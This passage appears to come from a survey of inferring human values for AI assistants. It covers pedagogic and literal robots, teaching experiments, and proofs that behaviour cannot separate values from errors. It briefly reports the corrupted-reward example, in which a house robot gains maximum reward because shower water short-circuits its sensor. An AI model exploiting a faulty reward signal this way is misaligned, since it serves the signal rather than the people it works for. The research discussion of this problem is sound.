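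- The pedagogic robot, R1, assumes that it is watching H1. After a walk on the pavement, it is certain that the grass is off limits, because H1 would otherwise have used it.

Fisac and colleagues call this robot pragmatic. In principle the recursion can continue, with a person who teaches R1 and a robot that expects this.

R0 draws too weak a conclusion when a teacher walks on the pavement, and R1 draws too strong a conclusion when the walker isn't teaching. If the grass is fine, H0 still takes the pavement half the time, and R1 then becomes certain that the grass isn't fine. Each pair's score in the table is the squared difference between the robot's probability that the grass is fine and the truth (1 if it is fine, 0 if it isn't), averaged over both possibilities.

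| Person | Robot | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Pedagogic, H1 | Pedagogic, R1 | 0 |
| Pedagogic, H1 | Literal, R0 | 0.06 |
| Literal, H0 | Literal, R0 | 0.17 |
| Literal, H0 | Pedagogic, R1 | 0.25 |

Milli and Dragan prove that the order is the same in every game where the two players share a payoff. Write U(H, R) for the payoff when person H plays with robot R. Then

U(H1, R1) ≥ U(H1, R0) ≥ U(H0, R0) ≥ U(H0, R1).

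The proof takes one line for each inequality:

1. R1 is the best response to H1, so U(H1, R1) ≥ U(H1, R0).
2. H1 does at least as well with R0 as H0 does, so U(H1, R0) ≥ U(H0, R0).
3. R0 is the best response to H0, so U(H0, R0) ≥ U(H0, R1).

The theorem requires little of the person. H1 can be a clumsy teacher, as long as the teaching does no harm with R0. But the robot must respond perfectly to the person it assumes.

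The ranking shows something narrower than Milli and Dragan's conclusion that literal interpretation is more robust. It compares a misread teacher with a misread non-teacher, and the teacher is easier for R0 to learn from in the first place. A designer can't choose the person, so they need to know how much worse the wrong robot does than the right one with each kind of person. The ranking doesn't show this.

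Suppose the robot can later take a shortcut across the grass, worth 3 if the grass is fine to walk on and −1 if it is off limits, or go round for 0. After the person walks on the pavement, R0 takes the shortcut, since a one-third chance of 3 outweighs a two-thirds chance of −1, while R1 goes round. R1 averages 1.5 with a teacher and 0.75 with a non-teacher, while R0 averages 1 with either. The ranking still holds, but choosing the wrong robot loses 0.5 with a teacher and only 0.25 with a non-teacher. If both kinds of people were equally common, the designer should choose the pedagogic robot. Which robot is safer therefore depends on the task and on how people actually behave.

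### How people taught in a gridworld

Milli and Dragan tested their robots on data that Ho, Littman and colleagues (2016) had collected from 60 people online for *Showing versus Doing*. Each participant moved a marker across a grid to a goal worth 10 points. On the way were tiles of three colours, and each colour was either safe or took away 2 points per step, so there were eight possible reward functions. Ho and colleagues told every participant which colours were safe and paid them two cents per point. They told half the participants that another person would watch their route and apply what it taught them to a different grid, and that this person's points would count towards the participant's bonus.

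The participants who were trying to teach, by contrast, passed through several safe colours, stayed on safe coloured tiles when plain ones were available, and looped back and forth where two safe colours met. Ho and colleagues found that even a standard IRL algorithm, which assumes that people are simply doing the task, learned more from these routes.

Milli and Dragan had a literal and a pedagogic robot guess which of the eight rewards lay behind each route. The literal robot assumed a Boltzmann chooser. The pedagogic robot assumed a Boltzmann chooser with a modified reward, which adds to the points for each step a bonus for teaching:

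r′ = r + κ · (increase in the literal robot's belief in the true reward)

The parameter κ sets how much the person cares about teaching. Milli and Dragan took its value and the amount of noise from *Effectively Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations* (2018), where Ho, Littman and colleagues had chosen them so that simulated routes resembled people's.

As the ranking predicts, the pedagogic robot did worse with people who weren't teaching than the literal robot did with people who were, and the difference was significant. But the literal robot also did slightly better than the pedagogic one with people who were trying to teach. That difference was not significant, so it is safest to conclude that the literal robot did at least as well. The pedagogic robot should have done better if people taught the way it assumed, and it did when Milli and Dragan replaced the participants with simulated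 teachers who followed the model.

Some people in the teaching group may not have taught. The pedagogic model was the better fit for only 70.0 per cent of that group, whereas the literal model was the better fit for 89.7 per cent of participants who were only doing the task. When Milli and Dragan simulated a group in which 70 per cent followed the pedagogic model and the rest the literal one, the pedagogic robot's accuracy fell to 90 per cent, while the literal robot's hardly changed.

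This explains only part of the result, because a pedagogic robot with 90 per cent accuracy would still have beaten the literal one. People must also have departed from the model in ways that the researchers did not identify. Giving the pedagogic robot a blend of the two models, which fitted the participants far better than either alone, did not improve its guesses. (Milli and Dragan also prove that a model which predicts behaviour better can be worse for inferring rewards.)

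The experiment tested one formula for teaching, with one set of parameters, on one kind of grid. Human observers, who have their own understanding of how people teach, did benefit slightly from expecting to be taught. In the 2018 study, Ho and colleagues showed 464 of the recorded routes to new participants, who judged which colours were safe. They told some participants that the demonstrator was trying to teach them, which raised the odds of a correct judgement by about 14% and made those participants more confident. The benefit did not differ significantly between routes meant to teach and routes that weren't.

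Whether the demonstrator had really been teaching mattered more. Teaching raised the odds by a factor of about 1.5. This fits Milli and Dragan's proposal to make robots that are easier to teach instead of robots that depend on a detailed theory of teaching. A simple robot may be better if people can predict what it will learn from them.

### Solving the game in one round

Even a designer who is sure that people teach may be unable to compute the equilibrium. Fisac and colleagues concede that their method is intractable in general, because the robot has to plan over every belief it might form. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac identify a class of games in which one pass through the recursion is enough to find the equilibrium. That pass starts with a literal human, then moves to a literal robot, a pedagogic human and finally a pedagogic robot.

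They illustrate it with a person and a robot who take turns building one of two shapes. Two blocks are already stacked, and each player has one block left. The wide shape needs both blocks at the side. The tall shape needs one at the side and one on top, in either order. Suppose the robot gives the wide shape a probability of 0.2, and the person puts a block at the side. A person who ignored the robot would always do that if they wanted the wide shape, and half the time if they wanted the tall one. The literal robot's probability for the wide shape therefore rises to 0.2/(0.2 + 0.4), or one third. The tall shape is still more probable, so the robot puts its block on top and completes it. If the person had put their block on top instead, the robot would have been certain that they wanted the tall shape. A person who wants the wide shape therefore cannot get it.

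A pedagogic person who wants the tall shape puts their block on top, because a block at the side would leave the literal robot unsure which shape they want. The pedagogic robot expects this, so it reads a block at the side as a request for the wide shape. As the person's β grows, the probability that the pedagogic robot gives to the wide shape approaches 1, whatever probability it started with.

The argument works only if the imagined literal robot sometimes makes mistakes. If that robot always acted on the likelier shape, it would complete the tall one after either move, and a person who wanted the tall shape would have no reason to prefer the top. The person must also be quite reliable. Suppose the imagined robot chooses with β = 1 and the person places a block at the side. If the person's β is 2, the pedagogic robot gives the wide shape a probability of 0.42, so it would still build the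 wrong shape. If the person's β is 5, the probability is 0.71.

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that, with a perfectly rational person and robot, the result is an optimal equilibrium of the whole game under two conditions. Every goal must have signalling actions that no other goal shares, and the person must lose nothing by signalling. The computing time is then proportional to the product of the numbers of goals, human actions and robot actions. The office-supplies game fails the second condition, because the person had to give up 0.02 to signal.

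They also respond to Milli and Dragan. A pedagogic robot, they argue, is more responsive to what people do, and so gives them more control, however accurate its human model is. In the block game, a person who knows how the robot reads their moves can indeed get either shape. But someone who wants the tall shape and isn't thinking about the robot puts their block at the side half the time, and the pedagogic robot then builds the wide one. If one person in five wants the wide shape, and people and robots otherwise make no mistakes, the pairs build the right shape this often:

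| | Pedagogic robot | Literal robot |
|---|---|---|
| Person teaches | 100% | 80% |
| Person ignores the robot | 60% | 80% |

The extra control is valuable to people who learn the convention. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac tested the method only in simulation, so it is still unknown how many people would learn the convention.

### Learning to understand each other

Ananthakrishnan and colleagues let the two players work out a convention over many rounds. Their assistant, which sees the reward after every round, needs no model of how people teach. It runs a separate trial-and-error learner for each action the person can take.

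The assumptions are instead about how the person learns. In each round, the person knows their current preference and uses the preferences from earlier rounds to compute a good plan for both players. They then play their half of the plan, even if the assistant hasn't yet learned the other half. The algorithm rarely changes plans, so the assistant has time to learn its half. The whole sequence of preferences must be fixed before play begins, which excludes people whose tastes change in response to the assistant's actions.

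If both players follow their algorithms for T rounds, their total reward is at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63 per cent, of what the best fixed pair of policies would have earned, minus a shortfall that grows roughly as T^(3/4). If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the shortfall over 10,000 rounds is 1,000, or 0.1 per round, ignoring constants and logarithms. If the players agree beforehand on a code that lets the human specify a new policy for the assistant through a sequence of actions, the shortfall grows only as √T, which gives 0.01 per round in the same example.

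The 63 per cent comes from diminishing returns. An assistant's policy is in effect a list of actions the person can take, each paired with the assistant's reply, and the person picks the entry most useful for today's preference. Each new entry adds less as the list grows, and for problems with this structure efficient algorithms can guarantee 1 − 1/e, or about 63 per cent, of the optimum. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share in assistance games, unless a standard conjecture in complexity theory is false.

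These are the first efficient algorithms with a proven guarantee for repeated assistance games. But real people don't follow the part of the algorithm assigned to the human, and an assistant often can't observe how much its help was worth to them.

### When an action is a message

An assistant that can't see the reward has to decide whether an action was meant to teach it. In the grass example, if the person walks on the pavement, there is a one-third chance that the grass is fine to walk on if they were just walking, and no chance if they were teaching. A robot that starts with even odds on the two intentions puts the chance at one-fifth. The person's values and route are the same in all three cases, so the robot's conclusion differs only because of what it assumes about their intention.

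Behaviour provides some evidence of whether someone intends to teach. A person who only wants to reach the goal has little reason to loop across safe tiles. In *Communication in Action*, Ho and colleagues modelled an observer who was unsure whether a demonstrator meant to be informative, and the observer thought this more probable for people who had been asked to teach. But ordinary actions are weaker evidence. A single walk on the pavement lowers the probability that the person is a teacher only from 0.5 to 0.4. If the grass is off limits, teachers and non-teachers both take the pavement every time, so the robot could not tell them apart however many walks it saw. It would still need to know which they are to interpret what they do at the next lawn.

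Knowing that an action is a message does not settle its meaning either. Fisac and colleagues imagine a person with a blue and a red button, who can ask a robot for a blue or a red object. The obvious convention is to press the button that matches the object. But if the person expects the robot to fetch the red object when they press blue, they will press blue when they want red, and this convention is an equilibrium too. Ten presses of the blue button are equally probable under both conventions, though the person wants the blue object under one and the red object under the other. Fisac and colleagues expect people to settle on the obvious convention, but the presses can't confirm that assumption. An assistant that saw the reward, like that of Ananthakrishnan and colleagues, could learn either convention.

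Conversation makes some of these intentions explicit, since an answer to a question is a message. In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) built a language-model assistant that asks a question when the expected improvement in its help outweighs the burden on the user. On a benchmark of household tasks, it satisfied 56 to 59 per cent of simulated users' preferences, compared with 44 per cent for an assistant trained to ask questions, and it asked about a fifth as many questions.

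This assistant also depends on a human model. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues fix in advance how a user with a given intention would answer or correct the assistant, and they note that solving the game gives the best assistance only relative to that model. In one version of their game, the user can correct the assistant's action or end the conversation. The user may end it because they are satisfied or because they have given up on explaining.

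## The view that behaviour alone cannot separate values from errors

The noisily rational model and the teaching models both fix the planner, the map from a person's reward function to their behaviour, so the machine infers only the reward. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that a machine can't infer the planner and the reward together from behaviour alone, even if it knows what the person would do in every situation. They also argue that a preference for simple explanations doesn't help.

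### Any reward fits any behaviour

Suppose someone always takes salad when they eat alone and cake when they eat with friends. If these are the only two states, this is their whole policy, π. They may value salad more in both states but give in to company. They may value cake more in both states but deny themselves when nobody is there to encourage them. Or they may value salad more when alone and cake more with friends, and make no mistakes.

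Each of these accounts is a planner-reward pair (p, R) compatible with π, meaning that p(R) = π. Armstrong and Mindermann's first theorem has two halves:

- For every policy π and every reward function R, there is a planner p such that p(R) = π.
- For every planner p that can produce π at all, there is a reward function R such that p(R) = π.

The planner that returns π whatever reward function it receives proves the first half. The second half is true by definition, and it excludes only planners that never produce π, such as one that takes cake in every state. The person might therefore value the opposite of what they take in both states, or value nothing.

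Observing the person in new environments, as Amin and Singh proposed, doesn't help separate their values from their errors. It only makes π a longer list of what the person does, and the one-line proof still applies.

The theorem would matter less if an assistant could find a cautious policy that does tolerably well whatever the person values. Armstrong and Mindermann rule this out with a bound on regret. Whatever policy the assistant follows, some reward function makes its regret at least half as large as the worst regret any policy could have:

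max_R Reg(π, R) ≥ ½ · max_{π′, R} Reg(π′, R)

Here π is the assistant's policy, and π′ ranges over all the policies it could have followed.

Suppose the assistant orders two lunches, one for each state, and every dish is worth between −1 and 1. The worst possible pair of orders loses 2 points per lunch, or 4 in total, so the bound is 2. The proof pairs each reward with its reverse:

1. Take the reward R with the widest gap between the best total, M, and the worst total, m. In the canteen, M is 2 and m is −2.
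2. If the assistant's orders earn V under R, its regret is M − V.
3. Under −R, the same orders earn −V and the best possible total is −m, so the regret is V − m.
4. The two regrets add up to M − m, so at least one of them is half of M − m or more.

An assistant that chooses each lunch by coin toss earns 0 on average and has a regret of 2 under either reward. Watching the person eat therefore gives an assistant no better guarantee than tossing a coin.

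The bound comes from *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017), which studies agents that receive a possibly false reward signal. In one example, a house robot gets the maximum reward in the shower because the water short-circuits its sensor. If any kind of corruption is possible, the robot can't tell whether the high reward for the shower is false or the reward for baking cakes is. In Armstrong and Mindermann's version, the unknown planner replaces the unknown corruption.

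Both results concern the worst case. A machine that assigns some planners much higher probability than others may, by its own estimate, do far better than a coin toss. But there must be a reason to favour those planners, and the obvious candidate is simplicity.

### Three pairs that fit everyone

Armstrong and Mindermann construct three "degenerate" planner-reward pairs that fit any policy π. They use two simple planners. The greedy planner, p_g, takes the action with the highest immediate reward in the current state. The indifferent planner, p_π, ignores the reward and returns π. They also define a reward function, R_π, which gives 1 for the action the person actually takes in a state and 0 for any other.

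The pairs are (p_π, 0), (p_g, R_π) and (−p_g, −R_π). The 0 stands for a reward function that is zero everywhere, and −p_g is the planner that takes the action with the *lowest* immediate reward. In the canteen they look like this:

| Pair | Salad alone | Cake alone | Salad with friends | Cake with friends | How the planner chooses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent, (p_π, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Follows π regardless of reward |
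| Greedy, (p_g, R_π) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | Takes the highest number |
| Anti-greedy, (−p_g, −R_π) | −1 | 0 | 0 | −1 | Takes the lowest number |

In every row, the planner chooses salad when the person is alone and cake when they are with friends. An assistant that adopted the indifferent pair would have no reason to order one dish over another. With the greedy pair, it would order what the person already eats and could never help them correct a mistake, because under this pair they never make one. With the anti-greedy pair, it would order cake when they are alone and salad when they are with friends, because it would treat all their choices as mistakes.

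### Why a preference for simplicity does not help

Many hypotheses fit any set of data, and scientists manage partly by preferring simple ones. Results like the regret bound, called no-free-lunch theorems, usually no longer apply once simpler hypotheses have a higher prior probability. Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that preferring simplicity does not solve the problem of separating values from errors in behaviour. A NeurIPS reviewer of an earlier draft of their paper thought the regret bound added little to Everitt and colleagues' theorem, and called the argument about simplicity the main new contribution.

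The measure of simplicity is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a description of an object. A row of a thousand nines has low complexity because a short program can print it, while a thousand random digits almost certainly have no description much shorter than the digits themselves. A common simplicity prior halves the probability of a hypothesis for every extra bit in its shortest program.

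The argument relies on six basic operations, each of which a short program can carry out in any ordinary programming language:

| Operation | Starts from | Produces |
|---|---|---|
| f₁ | A planner p | The pair (p, 0) |
| f₂ | A reward function R | The pair (p_g, R) |
| f₃ | A pair (p, R) | The policy p(R) |
| f₄ | A pair (p, R) | The pair (−p, −R) |
| f₅ | A policy π | The indifferent planner p_π |
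| f₆ | A policy π | The reward function R_π |

A program that outputs the simplest pair compatible with π can be extended with f₃, which runs the planner on the reward and so computes π. Adding f₅ and then f₁ turns π into the indifferent pair. Adding f₆ and then f₂ instead gives the greedy pair, and f₄ turns the greedy pair into the anti-greedy one. Armstrong and Mindermann call a programming language *c-reasonable* if none of these conversions, nor f₄ on its own, adds more than c bits. In such a language, each degenerate pair takes at most c more bits to specify than the simplest compatible pair.

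The function f₄, which turns (p, R) into (−p, −R), also gives a second result. Applying it adds at most c bits of complexity, and applying it again restores the original pair, so the complexities of the two pairs differ by at most c bits. Whatever the correct account of a person is, an account that gives them exactly the opposite values is therefore about as simple.

The opposite account can also be plausible. Suppose the right account of the person in the canteen is that they value salad, so they choose well when they pick salad alone and badly when they pick cake with friends. The opposite account is that they value cake, mistakenly deny themselves cake when alone, and choose well when friends encourage them to have it.

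How much these results matter depends on c. If c is 10, a simplicity prior could still favour the right pair over its reverse by a factor of 2¹⁰, or about 1,000. The same reviewer asked for an upper bound on c, pointing out that the number of candidate programs grows exponentially with c, so being among the simplest pairs means little when c is large. Armstrong and Mindermann leave c to judgement, counting a language as reasonable if its c seems low enough. In an ordinary programming language, reversing a reward takes a minus sign, so the advantage would probably be small, and there is no obvious reason why it should favour the right pair. No observation could increase the advantage, because both pairs predict the same behaviour.

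The choice of language can also defeat the argument. One could invent a language in which the single symbol "0" stands for the right planner and reward, and every other pair has an extremely long description. The complexities of an object in two languages differ by at most a constant, but that constant can be as large as one likes. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge this and say that what makes a language reasonable is an old and open problem. But the invented language is a weak objection, because whoever designed it would already have to know which pair was right, and would have put that knowledge into the prior.

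Other measures of simplicity have similar problems. Limiting only the planner's complexity doesn't rule out the greedy pair, which has a very simple planner, and limiting only the reward's complexity doesn't rule out the indifferent pair. Even if the planner and reward must be about equally complex, a pair can use the indifferent planner in some states and the greedy one in others. In the canteen, the person could follow the indifferent planner when alone and the greedy one with friends.

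Counting a program's running time as well as its length would penalise a greedy planner that recomputes what the person would do for every action it compares. But Armstrong and Mindermann show that a planner able to read the program for the reward could avoid this penalty by recognising R_π and running π only once. The indifferent planner doesn't repeat the computation, so it would avoid the penalty too.

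### The step that remains a conjecture

These proofs show that the degenerate pairs are close to the minimum complexity, but not that the pair people would accept is further from it. If the accepted pair were itself the shortest description of someone's behaviour, the degenerate pairs would be built from it and would usually be slightly longer, so a simplicity prior would rank the accepted pair first. Armstrong and Mindermann think the accepted pair is considerably more complex than the minimum, but they state this as a conjecture and call their arguments for it mostly qualitative. An earlier draft assumed a formal version of the claim, which the NeurIPS reviewer found plausible but insufficiently justified.

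On this view, an account of human error has to be detailed. In one experiment, thinking about the last digits of their social security number changed how much people would pay for goods, an instance of anchoring bias. A planner has to include this bias and also specify how strong it is and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. An accepted pair therefore determines how much value the person loses through error in every state. That loss is zero everywhere for the indifferent and greedy pairs, and the same at every step for the anti-greedy pair.

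This shows that the accepted pair of rationality model and values is complex, but human behaviour is complex too, and the difference in complexity between the two is what matters. A long program for a person's biases might still be the shortest way to generate their behaviour.

A stronger argument is that the accepted pair contains information that behaviour lacks. *Toy model of preference, bias, and extra information* (2021) illustrates this with an auction in which people do best to bid what the chocolate is worth to them. A bidder values one kind at €40 and the other at €30. The auctioneer first mentions the number 60 or the number 0, and then describes the chocolate as "sweet" if it is milk and "sour" if it is dark. The bids are:

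| | "Sweet" (milk) | "Sour" (dark) |
|---|---|---|
| After hearing 60 | €50 | €40 |
| After hearing 0 | €30 | €20 |

The bids fit six explanations, two in which the bidder prefers milk chocolate and four in which they prefer dark. The most obvious is that the bidder prefers milk and the number biases their bid by €10. They might instead enjoy naming prices close to a number they have just heard, and be willing to pay €10 for the pleasure, in which case they aren't biased. Or they might prefer dark chocolate, while the pleasant associations of "sweet" add €10 to a bid and the unpleasant associations of "sour" subtract €10. The effect of the words could also be either a bias or a real change in how much the bidder enjoys the chocolate. Choosing one of six equally probable explanations takes log₂ 6, or about 2.6, bits of information that the bids don't contain.

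Letting the bidder choose the number would not settle whether they enjoy matching it or are biased by it. Someone who enjoys matching it might choose 0, to get both the pleasure and a low price, while someone who knows they are biased might choose the price they already had in mind. But we can still describe a bidder who chooses that price as fully rational by adding a further taste for naming one's own valuation when asked. This looks contrived because we reasonably assume that people want money, spend it fairly sensibly and may know about their own biases, but the machine doesn't get those assumptions from the bids.

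People also disagree about what counts as an error, which is further evidence that they add something of their own. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a study in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. In another study, people disagreed about the rational answer to the Allais paradox, a puzzle about choosing between lotteries, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for the other side. Even the order of the questions can affect how people describe their own values. An accepted pair would therefore partly reflect who judged it and when.

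However, extra information doesn't automatically make the shortest program longer. Every program that generates a person's behaviour, including the shortest, also settles matters that the behaviour leaves open. The conjecture requires that no short program can recover people's judgements about error from behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann's remaining argument, which they describe as indicative but not a proof, is that philosophers and economists have looked for such a method for a very long time without success.

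One can object that this reasoning would also discredit physics. Physicists explain events by laws and initial conditions, and a degenerate alternative with an empty initial state and a law that lists everything that happens later always fits too. The true laws are complicated, and physicists haven't finished finding them either, yet few people conclude that simplicity is useless in physics.

The comparison weakens the arguments from complexity and from past failure, but the two cases differ in how much further evidence could help. A physicist who wants to know what would happen under other initial conditions can often set up those conditions and look. Armstrong and Mindermann's machine already has a full description of what the person would do in every situation, and that description leaves open which of those actions are mistakes.

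Economists make a similar distinction. Rawat and Rust (2026) explain in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that a model needs to assume people are rational if it is used to recover their preferences, but not if it only summarises their behaviour. Economists use models that recover preferences to predict whether a new tax would leave people better off.

Even if the conjecture is false, the result about reversed pairs still holds. Simplicity might then rule out the degenerate pairs by a few bits, but it would not reliably distinguish a person's values from their opposite.

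### Evidence from inside the head

Supposing that the machine knows the whole policy makes the result stronger, even if it seems unrealistic, because a machine that has seen only some of the person's behaviour has less information. A better objection is that behaviour isn't the only evidence. Two people can act alike for different reasons, and a machine that could inspect their thinking might tell them apart.

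Armstrong and Mindermann give an example in which Alice is playing poker against Bob. She holds a full house, which Bob can beat only if he holds the two remaining tens. Bob has been betting confidently. Alice calls, which ends the hand. She may want the money and have calculated from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to seduce Bob by letting him win, and have concluded from his confidence that he holds the tens. Her call is consistent with both explanations, even though the two rewards are exact opposites.

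If Alice were a computer program, we could read it. In one version, she estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above one half, while in the other she estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below one half. Reading the program helps only if the part labelled as an estimate of her chances really is one. A human brain has no such labels, so someone would have to supply them.

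Armstrong's 2020 essay *Learning human preferences* develops the point by distinguishing three levels of knowledge about an agent: how it behaves, how its parts work, and which of those parts are its beliefs, its preferences and its means of choosing actions. Simplicity is a good guide for inferring a working model of the parts from behaviour, but a poor one for labelling them. The simplest labelling tends to put nearly everything under one heading, which produces the degenerate pairs again. Labelling the whole mechanism as the means of choosing actions gives the indifferent pair, and labelling it all as preferences gives the greedy pair.

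*Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever* (2017), where the argument first appeared, describes a simple agent that presses button 0 until an outsider presses a switch, then presses button 1 until someone presses the switch again, and so on. The agent might value pressing button 0, with the switch overriding its will much as forced brain surgery would. It might value pressing button 1, in which case the first press of the switch frees it from a constraint. Or the switch might change which button gives it pleasure. Knowing the agent's entire algorithm is not enough to determine which of these interpretations is correct.

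One could also restrict the planners in advance. The theorem allows any map from rewards to behaviour, including ones that no brain could plausibly implement. Some psychologists explain biases as sensible ways for a mind to use limited time and memory, and their theories could make some planners more probable than others. Armstrong and Mindermann accept that this might work in theory but think it would be extremely difficult in practice. They also object that it wrongly assumes people's goals are roughly those of evolution. Studies of how long people take or what they remember could support such a theory of the mind's limits. But to call a particular choice a sensible use of limited time and memory, one still has to say what the person was trying to achieve.

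### "Is", "ought" and how people read each other

In 1740 the philosopher David Hume objected to writers who move from claims about what is to claims about what ought to be without explaining the step. Armstrong and Mindermann describe their result as an instance of this problem. A person's behaviour is the "is", their reward function is the "ought", and inferring the reward function from the behaviour requires an extra assumption, in this case about the planner.

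The comparison conflates two steps, inferring what a person values from what they do and deciding from those values what a machine should do for them. The theorem concerns only the first step. Someone who believes that values are facts about the brain can accept it, since a fact can exist without showing in behaviour. The second step is closer to Hume's concern, and an assistance game takes it by defining the machine's reward as the human's. *The Specification Trap* (2025) criticises assistance games for this, calling it the gap between "is" and "ought" "presented as a modeling choice".

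The most natural reply to the argument is that people work out each other's goals all the time. If a colleague trips over a step, nobody thinks they wanted to fall. People often agree on these judgements and can use them to predict what someone will do next.

Armstrong and Mindermann answer that their theorem applies to human observers as much as to machines. If people agree about one another's values and mistakes, they must share assumptions that go beyond simplicity and that they did not learn from observation. *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance* describes people as taking a *preference stance*, in which they see something as having preferences without assuming that it pursues them rationally. The idea is close to the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance. Dennett proposed that we predict many things, from people to chess computers, by treating them as rational agents.

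This reply is convincing as far as the theorem goes. Correctly predicting the colleague's next step isn't evidence against the account that they wanted to fall, if that account is paired with a planner that makes the same predictions. But agreement among people is also weaker support than it looks, because it shows that they share assumptions, which could be wrong.

### Normative assumptions

Armstrong and Mindermann call the extra assumption needed to separate values from errors a *normative assumption*. It favours one planner-reward pair over another even though both produce the same policy, so no observation of the policy can confirm it. For example, assuming that β is positive in the Boltzmann model rules out a person who systematically picks what they value less.

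Armstrong proposes several others in his 2017 essay *Normative assumptions*, including that people's stated regret is accurate. Suppose that the person in the canteen says "I shouldn't have done that" whenever they have eaten cake with friends. On its own, this remark is one more piece of behaviour, and the greedy pair can fit it by adding a reward for saying those words. But if the machine assumes the remark is true, it follows that the person valued salad more than cake and that eating the cake was a mistake.

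The assumption that people feel the regret or delight they express fixes part of the reward without showing that they are rational in other respects, since they might have tried to hide their regret and failed. The assumption is also sometimes false, because people express regret to be polite and show delight at presents they dislike. If the machine has to distinguish sincere expressions from insincere ones, somebody has to decide which exceptions to add to the assumption.

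A broader assumption is that people's statements about their values are generally informative, but people lie, mislead and misjudge themselves. A designer could train the machine to discount false statements by giving it examples that others have labelled as lies. *Normative assumptions* points out that these labels are also human statements, open to the same doubts. Somebody who says "I am not racist" may be no more reliable when they add that they were telling the truth. Armstrong therefore thinks that defining human values as the output of such a procedure would be of some use but would probably fail badly in unusual cases.

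The same essay examines why people call anchoring a bias in the first place. Imagine three sales in which something the buyer has just heard changes the price they will pay:

- In a quiet classroom, the buyer hears a random number.
- The seller insults or compliments the buyer.
- The seller does the same, and the whole exchange will be broadcast to the public.

Armstrong would call the effect of the random number a bias, the effect of the public insult perfectly rational, and the effect of the private insult something in between. The buyer's behaviour has the same form in all three cases, but we judge it differently because we think people can reasonably care about insults and reputation, and not about a random number. On this account, judgements of rationality depend largely on a theory of what shouldn't matter.

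A reader's comment on *Normative assumptions* applies the argument to the standard demonstration of irrationality, in which someone with circular preferences keeps paying to swap one item for another until they have lost a lot of money. If they enjoyed the swapping, they would be paying for entertainment. We call it a mistake because we don't believe people enjoy such things.

Armstrong suggests teaching the machine to recognise the emotions people regard as important, and the stories they tell about themselves, before it interprets what they say. This still relies on human labels, as he admits, and different people and cultures would choose different ones. Armstrong expects it to work better than letting the machine draw its own categories from a mass of statements, but offers no test.

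The right reward function may be extremely complex, but the assumption that identifies it can be short. Suppose a program has one routine that scores outcomes and another that picks the action with the best score. The instruction "treat the scoring routine as the reward" is one sentence, even if the routine is many pages long. That instruction wouldn't work on a human brain, which has no such routine in plain view, but the example shows that a designer doesn't have to write out a person's values to identify them.

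Armstrong (2020), in *Learning human preferences*, asks how much a designer would need to point out for a machine to tell preferences from errors. In an optimistic scenario, the designer labels a few examples, such as "anchoring is a bias" or "people are at least weakly rational". The machine learns from these roughly what a preference is, and can then learn the rest from psychology papers, encyclopaedias and novels. Without the examples, that writing is only more behaviour. A machine could predict every word of a psychology paper and still treat the paper as something its author did, not as information about which choices are errors.

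In the pessimistic scenario, a machine trained on labelled examples of preferences and biases would classify those correctly but go wrong on new cases, because the two aren't separate kinds of thing in the brain. Anchoring looks formally like a taste for certain prices, and has little in common with hindsight bias or racial bias. Moral disapproval of impurity reuses some of the machinery of disgust. Each correction would help with only a few more cases. Armstrong stresses that greater intelligence wouldn't solve this, just as it wouldn't help someone sort pictures into categories that nobody had clearly defined. Asking the machine to copy the way people interpret one another may not help either, since it would first have to distinguish that ability from everything else the brain does.

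Which scenario is closer to the truth is partly an empirical question, and researchers have begun to build systems that depend on the answer. In *Supervised Reward Inference*, Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) accept that behaviour alone is not enough and train their system on behaviour whose reward is already known.

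## The view that biases can be learned from data

Psychologists have described many systematic errors that people make, and a machine can allow for a known error when it infers what someone values. Some researchers build a particular bias into the human model and estimate its strength from data. Others train a neural network to reproduce the person's whole planner. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorems apply to both approaches, so each needs an assumption that the observed behaviour doesn't supply.

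### Discounting and temptation

Many people would take $100 now over $110 tomorrow, but would rather have $110 in 31 days than $100 in 30. No constant discount factor can produce both choices. If each day of waiting multiplies the value of a sum by γ, the person compares 100 with 110γ in both cases, because the extra thirty days shrink both sums by the same factor.

Hyperbolic discounting can produce both. It gives a sum A that arrives after D days a present value of

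A / (1 + kD)

where k sets how steeply the person discounts. With k = 0.2 per day, $100 now is worth 100 and $110 tomorrow is worth 110/1.2 = 91.7, so the person takes the $100. From a month away, $100 in 30 days is worth 100/7 = 14.3 and $110 in 31 days is worth 110/7.2 = 15.3, so they plan to wait for the larger sum. They change their mind when the $100 is five days off, at which point each sum is worth 50. A machine that expects a constant discount factor and random noise has to treat one of the two choices as a slip, however regularly the person repeats it.

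*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) adds hyperbolic discounting and false beliefs to a Boltzmann chooser. From a few actions, the model jointly infers the person's utilities, beliefs, discount rate and noise. It also infers whether the person is *naive*, expecting to stick to today's plan, or *sophisticated*, foreseeing that they will be tempted to abandon it.

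They illustrate the difference with Alice and Beth, who both set out for a vegetarian café. The shortest route passes a doughnut shop after five minutes and reaches the café after seven. Suppose that k is 1 per minute, a doughnut is worth 10 and a meal at the café is worth 20. At the start, the café is worth 20/8 = 2.5 and the doughnut 10/6 = 1.7, so Alice, who is naive, sets off for the café. At the shop door, the doughnut is worth 10 and the café, still two minutes away, is worth 20/3 = 6.7, so she goes in. Beth has the same tastes but is sophisticated. She knows that she would stop for a doughnut on the short route, so she takes a nine-minute route that avoids the shop. The café is then worth 20/10 = 2.0 at the start, which is still more than the doughnut's 1.7.

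A machine can reverse this reasoning to infer Alice's values. If it knows that she is naive and that a doughnut is worth 10 to her, it can infer from her walk that the café is worth between 13.3 and 30. If the café were worth less, she would never have headed for it, and if it were worth more, she would have walked past the shop. A machine that expected only noise would be more likely to conclude that she prefers doughnuts.

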